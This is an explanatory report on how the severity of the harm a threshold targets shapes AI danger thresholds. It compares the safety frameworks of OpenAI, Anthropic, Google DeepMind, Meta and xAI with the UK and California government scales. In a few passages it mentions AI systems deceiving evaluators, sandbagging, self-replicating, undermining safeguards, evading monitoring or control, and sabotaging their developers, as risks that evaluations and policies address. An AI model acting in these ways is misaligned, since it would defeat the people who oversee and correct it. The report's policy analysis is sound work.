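# How the choice of catastrophe severity sets the danger threshold for AI

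## What does a severity level do in an AI danger threshold?

An AI danger threshold is the point beyond which a developer or government considers an AI system too dangerous to train further, release or use without additional safeguards. Many AI companies publish these thresholds in a safety framework, a policy that sets out which AI capabilities require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve of these policies, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon.

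Every AI danger threshold depends on a judgement about how bad an outcome must be before it counts. This judgement is the threshold's severity level. A policy may be meant to prevent an attack that kills fifty people, the breakdown of a continent's power and food supply, or the death of everyone. Policies do not always state the severity level, but every threshold needs one, because nobody can tell whether a capability is dangerous without first settling what the danger is.

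### From a harm to a test

The usual way to write a threshold is to work backwards from a harm. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, for example, starts with a set of catastrophic outcomes and describes threat scenarios for each, with separate scenarios for high-skill and low-skill attackers. It then identifies the capabilities that would let an attacker carry out a scenario, and sets the thresholds by how far an AI model would uniquely enable that scenario. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* follows the same order and covers catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI.

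Practitioners call the middle of this chain threat modeling. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes it as a method adapted from cybersecurity and national security for mapping the pathways from an AI model to a severe outcome. The chain ends with model evaluations, which test whether a given model has the capability that a pathway requires.

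A biological attack that kills a hundred people is at the lower end of severity. It could plausibly come from a small group without state backing that tries to produce a known agent. The group would have to conceive the attack, acquire and grow the agent, then prepare and release it, and an untrained group will probably fail at one of these stages. The concern is therefore that AI could help amateurs at the stages where they get stuck. A sensible test gives novices a set of laboratory problems, lets some use the model and others only a search engine, and measures uplift, the extra ability that the AI gives a person over the tools available without it.

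If the severity level rises from a hundred deaths to a hundred million and everything else stays the same, the scenario needs an agent that spreads from person to person faster than the public health response can contain it. The most likely attackers may then be a trained team that lacks one or two pieces of knowledge, rather than amateurs with a good tutor. The dangerous capability becomes help with problems that experts find hard. A study of novices can't detect that, so the developer has to recruit experts and write harder tasks.

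If the harm is instead a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, the scenario may not need a human attacker. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, discusses the capabilities that would matter here, including deception, autonomous replication (a system's ability to copy itself and keep running without help) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested). The novice study provides almost no evidence about these capabilities, even if a laboratory repeats it many times. An evaluator would instead put the model in a simulated company network and watch whether it copies itself or evades the monitoring.

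### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and risk tolerance

A developer can express a danger threshold as a capability threshold or a risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the standard account of both. It defines a capability threshold as a predefined capability at which additional safety measures become necessary, and a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. In its template for a risk threshold, an AI system may raise the probability that cybercriminals do economic damage of size X by at most Y percentage points.

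In that template, X is the severity level and Y is the risk tolerance, the highest probability of the harm (here, the largest increase in that probability) that the decision-maker will accept. Koessler and colleagues note that some standards bodies use "risk tolerance" to mean the whole risk threshold. Keeping the terms separate is useful because people can agree on Y and still disagree about X, and much of the argument over AI thresholds is about X.

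Examples from older industries show that Y means little on its own. American aviation rules allow a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year. Someone who compared the two probabilities without the harms and units of time would conclude that nuclear regulators tolerate far too much risk.

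A capability threshold has the form "if a model can do this, apply these safeguards", and it includes no probability and often no death toll. Developers like this form because they can test what a model does far more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. But X and Y still affect where the threshold is set. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting a risk threshold, modeling the pathways from AI capabilities to harm, and finding the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold. While risk estimates remain so poor, they want risk thresholds to inform this choice but not determine it.

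Their review of practice in 2024 found that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that was. They warn that this can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. Where nobody has set a likelihood Y, the threshold depends almost entirely on the severity level X, so changing X moves the threshold directly.

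There are other kinds of threshold too. A compute threshold is an amount of processing power used in training. It is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so regulators use it as a first filter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) adds outcome-based thresholds, which define threat scenarios. Some authors also speak of red lines, capabilities that they would not accept under any safeguards. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts. The respondents broadly agreed that there should be several types, each with its own purpose. They also agreed that thresholds need a justification, but not on what should justify any particular threshold. They may have disagreed because they had different harms in mind, but the survey was not designed to find out.

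### Four severity levels

Four levels cover most of what people mean when they call an AI system dangerous:

- Mass-casualty harm is an event that kills or gravely injures many people while society goes on functioning.
- Civilizational damage is harm that breaks the institutions or infrastructure on which large societies depend.
- Irreversible loss of human control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down AI systems, and never regain the ability.
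- Extinction is the death of all human beings.

The word "catastrophic" appears throughout AI policy, but it does not specify any one of these levels. The best-known attempt to bound it is in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). They judged that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, is too small to be a global catastrophe, and that one with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, such as an influenza pandemic, is large enough. They deliberately left the term vague between these figures, which differ by a factor of a thousand. Even the upper figure is far from the end of civilization, which survived the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars, all on their list of past catastrophes.

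Other authors define "catastrophic" differently. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for harms that affect about 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people, and still allow recovery. Baum, a researcher on global risks, gives no number and asks whether an event could significantly harm or destroy human civilization at the global scale, which is close to the level of civilizational damage. Several of the figures that AI developers and legislators have adopted are below even the 10,000 deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic thought too few for a catastrophe. Because the definitions vary so much, readers need the number in a safety framework to know what it means by "catastrophic".

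The upper end of the scale is usually called existential catastrophe, and two definitions dominate. In 2013 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined "existential risk", defined such a catastrophe as one in which intelligent life that began on Earth either dies out prematurely or permanently loses most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines it more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and sorts such catastrophes by what they lock in: a world without humans, a world whose civilization has collapsed for good, or a world in which civilization survives in a terrible form that nobody can undo. Greaves (2023) surveys the possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and treats Bostrom's and Ord's as essentially equivalent.

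These definitions do not match the four levels exactly. Civilizational damage qualifies only if the collapse is both global and irreversible (EA Forum, *Existential catastrophe*). An irreversible loss of human control qualifies if the world that follows has lost most of its potential value. Most people who worry about loss of control expect this, but it does not follow from the loss of control alone. Even human extinction might not qualify. Greaves observes that if AI systems replaced humanity and created great numbers of beings with good lives, the event need not be an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view. In this report, the severity level "extinction" means the death of all humans, whatever comes afterwards.

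Greaves argues that an event can be an existential catastrophe even if a good future remains possible. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship, propped up by advanced technology, that has a 1% chance of falling before humanity dies out. She argues that the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe because it moves so much probability from good futures to bad ones. She therefore prefers to define the term by the loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

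Severity has more than one dimension, so the four levels don't fit neatly on a single scale. They nearly do if we count only deaths, because a threshold for events that kill at least fifty people also covers events that kill five million, as well as extinction. But Bostrom and Cirkovic separate scope, the number of people affected, from intensity, how badly they are affected. In their diagram, a recession in one country and a genocide have the same scope but differ greatly in intensity. They count how long the harm lasts as part of scope, with a separate band for harms that reach across generations. They also add probability as a third variable, which in a danger threshold belongs to the risk tolerance.

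Which of two catastrophes is more severe can depend on whether severity is measured by deaths or by duration. A pandemic that kills 200 million people, after which societies rebuild within two generations, is far worse by deaths than a bloodless takeover by AI systems under which people live in comfort but never again decide anything important, though the takeover is worse by duration. Facts about AI can't settle which of them a threshold should treat as more severe. The ranking of the two worst levels is also open to dispute. Greaves notes that some philosophers doubt that premature extinction would be enormously bad, for instance because they think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, or because they give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness. People with such views may well rank a permanent tyranny as worse than extinction.

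A government that measures severity only in deaths can make its threshold strict for weapons and attacks by choosing a low death toll. But a bloodless takeover would not cross that threshold, however low the number, so the threshold gives no assurance about control.

### The useful-but-safe range

Thresholds are hard to set because dangerous capabilities usually have beneficial uses too. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a model that helps scientists develop new medicines but could also help terrorists develop new toxins. Both uses require the same knowledge of chemistry, so a developer who removes that knowledge to prevent the harmful use also loses the beneficial one.

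The capability limit is the most capable AI that a danger threshold allows with a given set of safeguards. AI in the useful-but-safe range is capable enough for valuable work and still within that limit. The lower end of the range depends on the work. A model needs a certain command of chemistry before it is useful to a pharmaceutical company, and no policy can change that. The upper end depends on the harm that the threshold is meant to prevent. If the harm is a poisoning with fifty victims, the limit in chemistry may fall below the level at which the model becomes useful, leaving the range empty until the developer finds better safeguards. The range is wide if the harm is extinction, because ordinary chemistry skills would hardly help anyone cause it.

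A single limit is a simplification, because a model has many capabilities and each severity level sets limits on different ones. A model can be strong in chemistry, for example, but weak at acting alone. Grey and Segerie draw the severity of possible harms as a curve that rises with AI capability, which they intend as an illustration and not as a forecast. The curve is useful as long as readers remember that it also treats many capabilities as one.

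A hypothetical case with invented numbers illustrates the difference. A developer has trained a model that tutors chemistry so well that it can coach someone with a little university science through making a known, non-contagious poison, correcting their mistakes along the way. The developer estimates that releasing the model without safeguards would raise the yearly probability of an attack with at least fifty deaths from 1% to 3%. The model is otherwise unimpressive. It loses track of any project that takes more than a day, it has never got past the monitoring software in a test, and its operators can switch it off at any time.

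Suppose the developer's threshold allows a model to raise the risk of mass-casualty harm by at most 0.5 percentage points. The model raises it by 2 points, so the developer may not release it as it stands. A filter that blocks nine in ten dangerous requests might cut the increase to about 0.2 points, if the risk falls in proportion, bringing the same model under the limit.

Suppose instead that the threshold is for extinction. A decision-maker will surely tolerate only a much smaller probability of that, say one in a million, which brings the limit back down. The smaller tolerance makes no difference for this model, because the developer's staff can describe no pathway from a chemistry tutor that cannot finish a two-day project to the death of eight billion people. Their estimate stays far below one in a million, so under this threshold the model is safe to release without a filter. Its abilities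 and test results have not changed, and the two extra percentage points of risk remain. With at least fifty deaths in each attack, that risk amounts to an average of at least one additional death a year, which a threshold for extinction does not count.

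## What severity levels have AI developers chosen?

AI developers have chosen very different severity levels, and several give no number. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms with thousands of victims, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a year later to meet new laws, starts at just over fifty deaths. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no general figure and mainly covers threats to humanity's existence or to the stability of global systems. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from specific catastrophic outcomes. METR's comparison also lists frameworks from xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, of which only xAI's puts numbers on the harm.

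| Developer | Document, version and date | Harm named | How the developer expresses severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | "Severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | "Systemic risk" | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, from a single incident |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | "Catastrophic risk" | Existential threats or destabilized global systems; no general figure |
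| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 2026 | "Severe" and "significant" harm | Two grades, in words |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, April 2026 | "Catastrophic outcomes" | Specific outcomes in three areas |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Catastrophic malicious use | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Risks to national security and large-scale public safety | In words |
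| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Severe risks to public safety | In words |

### OpenAI's move from "catastrophic" to "severe"

OpenAI (2023) released the first version of its Preparedness Framework as a beta on 18 December 2023. It covered "catastrophic risk", which the company defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people. The definition explicitly included existential risk.

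Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm". The threshold for economic damage stayed at hundreds of billions of dollars, the number of people harmed changed from "many" to thousands, and the definition no longer mentioned existential risk. Extinction is still in scope, because an event that kills everyone also kills thousands. The change matters more for a takeover by AI systems in which nobody is hurt. The 2023 wording covered this as an existential risk, but the 2025 wording does not clearly cover it if the economy keeps growing. OpenAI nevertheless tracks AI self-improvement partly because it could endanger human control of AI, a danger that the company's severity figures can't measure.

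OpenAI says it set a high severity threshold so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. This doesn't imply that the company finds a few hundred deaths tolerable. The argument is reasonable because a team responsible for every kind of harm may well spend most of its time on the frequent, small ones. But it depends on someone else applying suitably strict tests to harms below the threshold, such as a poisoning with 300 victims.

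This severity level is high by the standards of ordinary product safety. However, "thousands" of deaths is below Bostrom and Cirkovic's lower bound for a global catastrophe, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars is between their lower and upper bounds, a range they left vague.

OpenAI uses its severity figures mainly to decide which areas of capability to track. An area has to meet five criteria: it could plausibly lead to severe harm, AI offers a causal pathway to that harm, OpenAI can measure the relevant capability, the harm was not possible with the tools available in about 2021, and its effects are immediate or cannot be remedied. OpenAI credits Meta's earlier framework for part of this list. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified. AI-assisted fraud that took $20 billion a year from pensioners would fail the severity criterion, even if OpenAI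 could easily measure the capability involved.

Five other kinds of capability are only on a list for further research:

- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in tests
- autonomous replication
- the undermining of safeguards
- help with nuclear or radiological weapons

Four of the five relate to loss of control, which includes some of the worst outcomes. OpenAI keeps them on this list because it thinks they either need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously or create no direct risk by themselves, not because the harm would be too small. A framework with a high severity level can therefore have its firmest thresholds on the less severe harms, because those are easier to test for.

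Within each tracked area, OpenAI describes up to two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which refer to the same severity level. A High capability makes existing routes to severe harm considerably more dangerous, and a Critical capability opens an unprecedented route. OpenAI requires safeguards for High capabilities before it releases a model, and for Critical capabilities during development as well.

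The chemistry tutor in the earlier example shows that these thresholds follow the severity figures only loosely. The tutor would probably cross the High threshold, which covers meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, because it can coach a novice through making a known poison. Yet the attack it makes more likely would kill dozens of people, not thousands. A developer that set its threshold strictly by working backwards from thousands of deaths would have had no reason to stop this model.

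OpenAI has announced that it will revise its Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets out a plan to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but proposes no change to the severity figures. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the framework to classify its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity.

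### Anthropic's move away from a figure

Anthropic began with almost the same figures as OpenAI. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, described catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic (2026) lists seven versions between that one and the current one, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

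Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" as a general term for the gravest harms that advanced AI could cause, and gives two examples, "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning, not in any statutory sense. The policy's stated severity level has risen from mass-casualty harm to civilizational damage or worse.

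Anthropic's threshold for weapons within reach of novices is hard to square with the new definition, which one might expect to have made its thresholds much looser. The threshold applies to AI that significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Read literally, it covers almost no chemical weapons, because hardly any that such people could make would destabilize global systems, let alone threaten humanity's existence.

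Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Either the company uses "catastrophic" more loosely in its thresholds than in its definition, or it protects against harms well below the level its policy names.

The ambiguity matters because Anthropic also recommends a standard for every frontier developer. For weapons within reach of novices, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. If a model made an attack with 3,000 deaths noticeably more likely, its developer could not make that argument under the 2023 wording. A determined developer could make it under the 2026 wording, because the world's food supply, financial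 system and governments would still be functioning after 3,000 deaths in one city.

The other thresholds in version 3.4 use different measures of severity. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's benchmark is an event with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. For misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend), the harm is sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A change in probability counts as the harm, much as in Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe, and the sabotage may succeed years before anyone dies. Another threshold covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. A death toll would be an awkward measure for the last two dangers.

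Version 3.0, of February 2026, also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The severity level now matters less as part of a rule for stopping and more as a guide to what belongs in Anthropic's Risk Reports. The company publishes these every three to six months to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the catastrophic risks.

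### The other developers

Google DeepMind (2025) defined Critical Capability Levels in February 2025 as levels at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, keeps this definition. To find each level, the company traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them.

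Version 3.1 also introduces Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe risks that may appear in less capable models. They are a clear example of a lower severity level producing a lower capability threshold. Google DeepMind draws on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use, when a model is at a Critical level, but assesses the remaining risk without one when a model is at a Tracked level. So far the Tracked levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as machine-learning research and misalignment, but not cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. The passage that introduces the two kinds of level attaches no number to "significant" or "severe", so an outsider can't tell how much lower the Tracked threshold is.

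Meta's threshold has instead moved because the company changed how much a model must contribute to a catastrophe. Meta (2025) based the threshold in version 1.1 of its framework on whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to a catastrophic outcome. Under version 2, announced on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a model only has to contribute substantially to such a scenario, which it can do even if an attacker could get similar help elsewhere. The new wording can therefore cover less capable models without any change in how bad the outcome has to be. Like OpenAI with its research list, Meta also names possible catastrophic outcomes that it wants to study further before it sets thresholds for them.

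xAI's framework is about requests that carry a real risk of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. The company published these figures before California enacted its AI transparency law in September 2025, so the low figures in developers' documents don't all come from that law. Microsoft, whose framework happens to share its title with OpenAI's newer one, writes of public safety risks "at scale", and Amazon of severe risks to public safety. A hundred deaths could fit either phrase, and so could a million.

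### Two severity levels in one company

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations, including those under California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the company works with two severity levels at once.

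The newer document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's casualty figure is 40 to 200 times as high if "thousands" means 2,000 to 10,000, and its dollar figure is 200 to 1,000 times as high if "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion to $1 trillion.

Some real events have caused damage that falls between the two frameworks' dollar figures. NotPetya, a malware attack that spread from Ukraine in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate. An attack of that size carried out with AI would cause ten times the damage specified in the Frontier Governance Framework, but no more than a twentieth of the damage specified in the Preparedness Framework.

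The two documents also differ in how much money they equate with one death. Dividing the dollar figure by the number of deaths gives $20 million per death for the Frontier Governance Framework and $100 million for the Preparedness Framework, using the lower end of both its ranges. xAI's figures give $10 million, and Bostrom and Cirkovic's give $1 million. Nobody presents these ratios as the value of a life, but they affect how a framework treats cyberattacks, most of which cost money and kill no one. The higher the ratio, the larger a purely economic disaster must be to count as equal in severity to a given number of deaths.

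The Preparedness Framework is stricter than OpenAI's newer framework in some cases. It counts grave injuries as well as deaths, so a nerve gas attack that gravely injured 3,000 people and killed 40 would be a severe harm. The same attack would fall short of the newer framework's figure of 50 deaths, although it might reach the $1 billion in losses. The newer framework's figures also apply to "a single incident", a condition the Preparedness Framework's definition doesn't have. A hundred separate poisonings with 40 deaths each would therefore kill 4,000 people without reaching the 50-death figure. OpenAI could still treat either case as a systemic risk, because its definition of that term includes the two figures but isn't limited to them.

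Each document governs different decisions, with some overlap:

- The Frontier Governance Framework governs OpenAI's duties to regulators. It serves as the safety framework that California requires and as the public summary that the European code requires. It applies to models that those laws cover, mainly once OpenAI has deployed them externally.
- The Preparedness Framework governs what OpenAI does on its own account, whatever the amount of computing power behind a model. It contains the rule that OpenAI halts further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

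Both restrict deployment, so a new flagship model has to satisfy both.

The Frontier Governance Framework has the same capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons as the Preparedness Framework, although its severity level is at least 40 times lower and should therefore lead to lower thresholds. The second of its three risk tiers has the same wording as the High threshold: meaningful help that enables novices to create known threats. Its top tier repeats the Critical threshold, and its cyber tiers closely paraphrase the Preparedness Framework's cyber thresholds. The newer framework also has separate categories for harmful manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI describes its work on manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control, as exploratory.

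Two explanations are plausible. Attacks with 60 deaths and attacks with 6,000 may both become much more likely once AI can help novices, in which case one test can serve both severity levels. Or OpenAI may have written its thresholds around capabilities it knew how to test, and taken the severity figures from elsewhere. The second explanation seems more likely for chemical weapons, because a novice's chemical attack would rarely kill thousands.

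Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses only its own definition of "catastrophic risk". Where a law such as California's attaches specific thresholds to the term, Anthropic deals with them in separate compliance frameworks, because it wants the policy to stay focused on the risks that the company prioritizes most. The policy governs the company's own plans for safeguards and its Risk Reports, while the compliance frameworks govern its statutory duties. The policy's definition contains no number, so its severity level can't be compared exactly with California's, but its COVID-19 benchmark for novel weapons allows a rough comparison. Countries have recorded about seven million deaths from the disease, which is about 140,000 times California's threshold of fifty.

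### Severity figures without probabilities

All of these developers except xAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which acknowledged in 2025 that developers share no standard figure for severity. The lack of a standard would matter less if each framework also stated a risk tolerance, because readers could then see whether a developer with a high severity level makes up for it with a very low tolerance.

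Few frameworks come close to this. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%.

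SaferAI found that nearly every framework lacked a quantitative risk tolerance. Most companies also failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and most did not search systematically for risks that nobody had yet identified. SaferAI scored the written frameworks, so a company with careful habits but a vague policy would do badly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since published new versions of their frameworks.

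Developers use words rather than a probability to describe how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind wants the remaining risk at an "acceptable level". If a model with all its safeguards in place adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of an attack with 5,000 deaths, it causes an average of five additional deaths a year. If it adds a full percentage point, the average is fifty. Two reviewers at the same company could agree on these estimates and on the severity level, and still disagree about whether the company may release the model.

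## What severity levels have governments chosen?

Governments that have put a number on catastrophic harm from AI have chosen lower figures than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and xAI's framework. California's AI transparency law, in force since January 2026, treats a risk as catastrophic if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury. British officials, who score national emergencies from 1 to 5, would give 50 deaths a score of 3, which they label "moderate". The European Union's AI Act doesn't set a number.

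### Scales for other disasters

Governments were comparing floods with pandemics and terrorist attacks long before they wrote AI laws. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk and score its impact on seven dimensions, among them human welfare, essential services, the economy and security. These are the scales for deaths and economic cost:

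| Score | Label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

California's alternative to its 50 people is $1 billion, which is somewhat less than £1 billion, so it also scores a 3. The scale does not seem to have changed since. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, rates a cyberattack on water infrastructure as moderate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, that still means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

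According to the Frontier Model Forum, the UK's National Risk Register classifies any event with more than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds in damage, as catastrophic. This slightly oversimplifies the 2025 edition, in which officials combined the scores for all seven dimensions. A disaster with 1,100 deaths and few other effects could have received a lower overall rating. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) states that the most severe consequences drive the overall score. In the 2026 edition, officials raised water supply failure to catastrophic because of its effects on essential services.

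The top score on the British scale, 5, has no upper limit. A dam failure with 1,500 deaths and a pandemic with 300,000 both score 5 for deaths, as would human extinction. Officials also leave out highly unlikely versions of each risk, so they would probably never score an extinction scenario. The scale suits its purpose of planning hospitals, stockpiles and rescue services for emergencies that a country can survive.

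AI itself has no impact score. The 2026 guide lists it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that officials assess by a separate method, although they must also show how AI could make acute emergencies worse. Jarvis (2026), a minister, was asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his written answer to Parliament, he replied that the government keeps all the register's risks under review and that the 2025 edition already refers to AI as a chronic risk.

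The United States has defined catastrophe in both words and numbers. The January 2008 *Glossary and Acronyms* from FEMA, the federal emergency agency, defines a catastrophic incident as one with "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" that severely affect the population, the economy or government functions, among other things. Because the definition gives no figure, officials can decide case by case what qualifies. But an AI developer has to choose its tests years before any incident, and it can't determine from "extraordinary" whether to test for attacks that would kill a hundred people or a hundred thousand.

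*The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security led, had the more modest aim of identifying events that would test the whole nation's preparedness. Its thresholds depended on the type of event:

- more than $100 million in direct economic losses for an earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire
- at least $1 billion in losses for a cyberattack on data
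- one death, or $100 million in losses, for a cyberattack that causes physical effects
- one death for a dam failure

Some events, including nuclear terrorism, had no minimum, because their psychological impact alone could make them national events. The department never treated its thresholds for deaths and for money as equivalent, and it reported the two losses separately. AI laws and safety frameworks usually put a death threshold and a money threshold in one definition, which can lead readers to convert one into the other.

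The assessment covered only events with a distinct beginning and end. It left out car accidents and cancer, which kill far more Americans than most of the disasters on its list. A similar restriction to single events is one of the most important parts of California's AI law.

### California's two bills

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. An early version, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered models that could enable the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with "mass casualties", but it did not specify how many casualties that meant. It also covered models that could lead to at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed autonomously.

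The version of the bill that the legislature passed would have barred developers from using a model commercially or publicly if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling such a harm, as ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech.

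Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes part of his veto message. In that part, he did not dispute the $500 million figure, and he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and how their capabilities were developing.

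Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The law calls a risk catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and the harm would be large enough: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion worth of property damaged or lost. A developer's frontier model must also contribute materially to the harm. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

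- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition sets a severity level but no risk tolerance. "Material" presumably rules out remote possibilities, but two developers could reasonably disagree about whether a 1% chance of an attack that kills 60 people is material.

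The law's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). The law does not prohibit any model for being too dangerous.

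### How the wording moves the threshold

SB 53 changed considerably in its last months. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published its second analysis of the bill, also titled *SB 53*, which covered what became the final text. Its first analysis covered the July 2025 version.

| Part of the definition | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
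| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm above $1 billion | Damage to "rights in money or property" | Damage to, or loss of, property |
| What counts as one event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model acts with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | The model acts with limited human intervention | The model acts with no meaningful human oversight |

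Of the changes in the table, only the lower casualty figure makes the law stricter. The others loosen it, and some harms that the July version covered are now outside the definition. Looking only at the casualty figure would therefore give the misleading impression that California had simply lowered its severity level.

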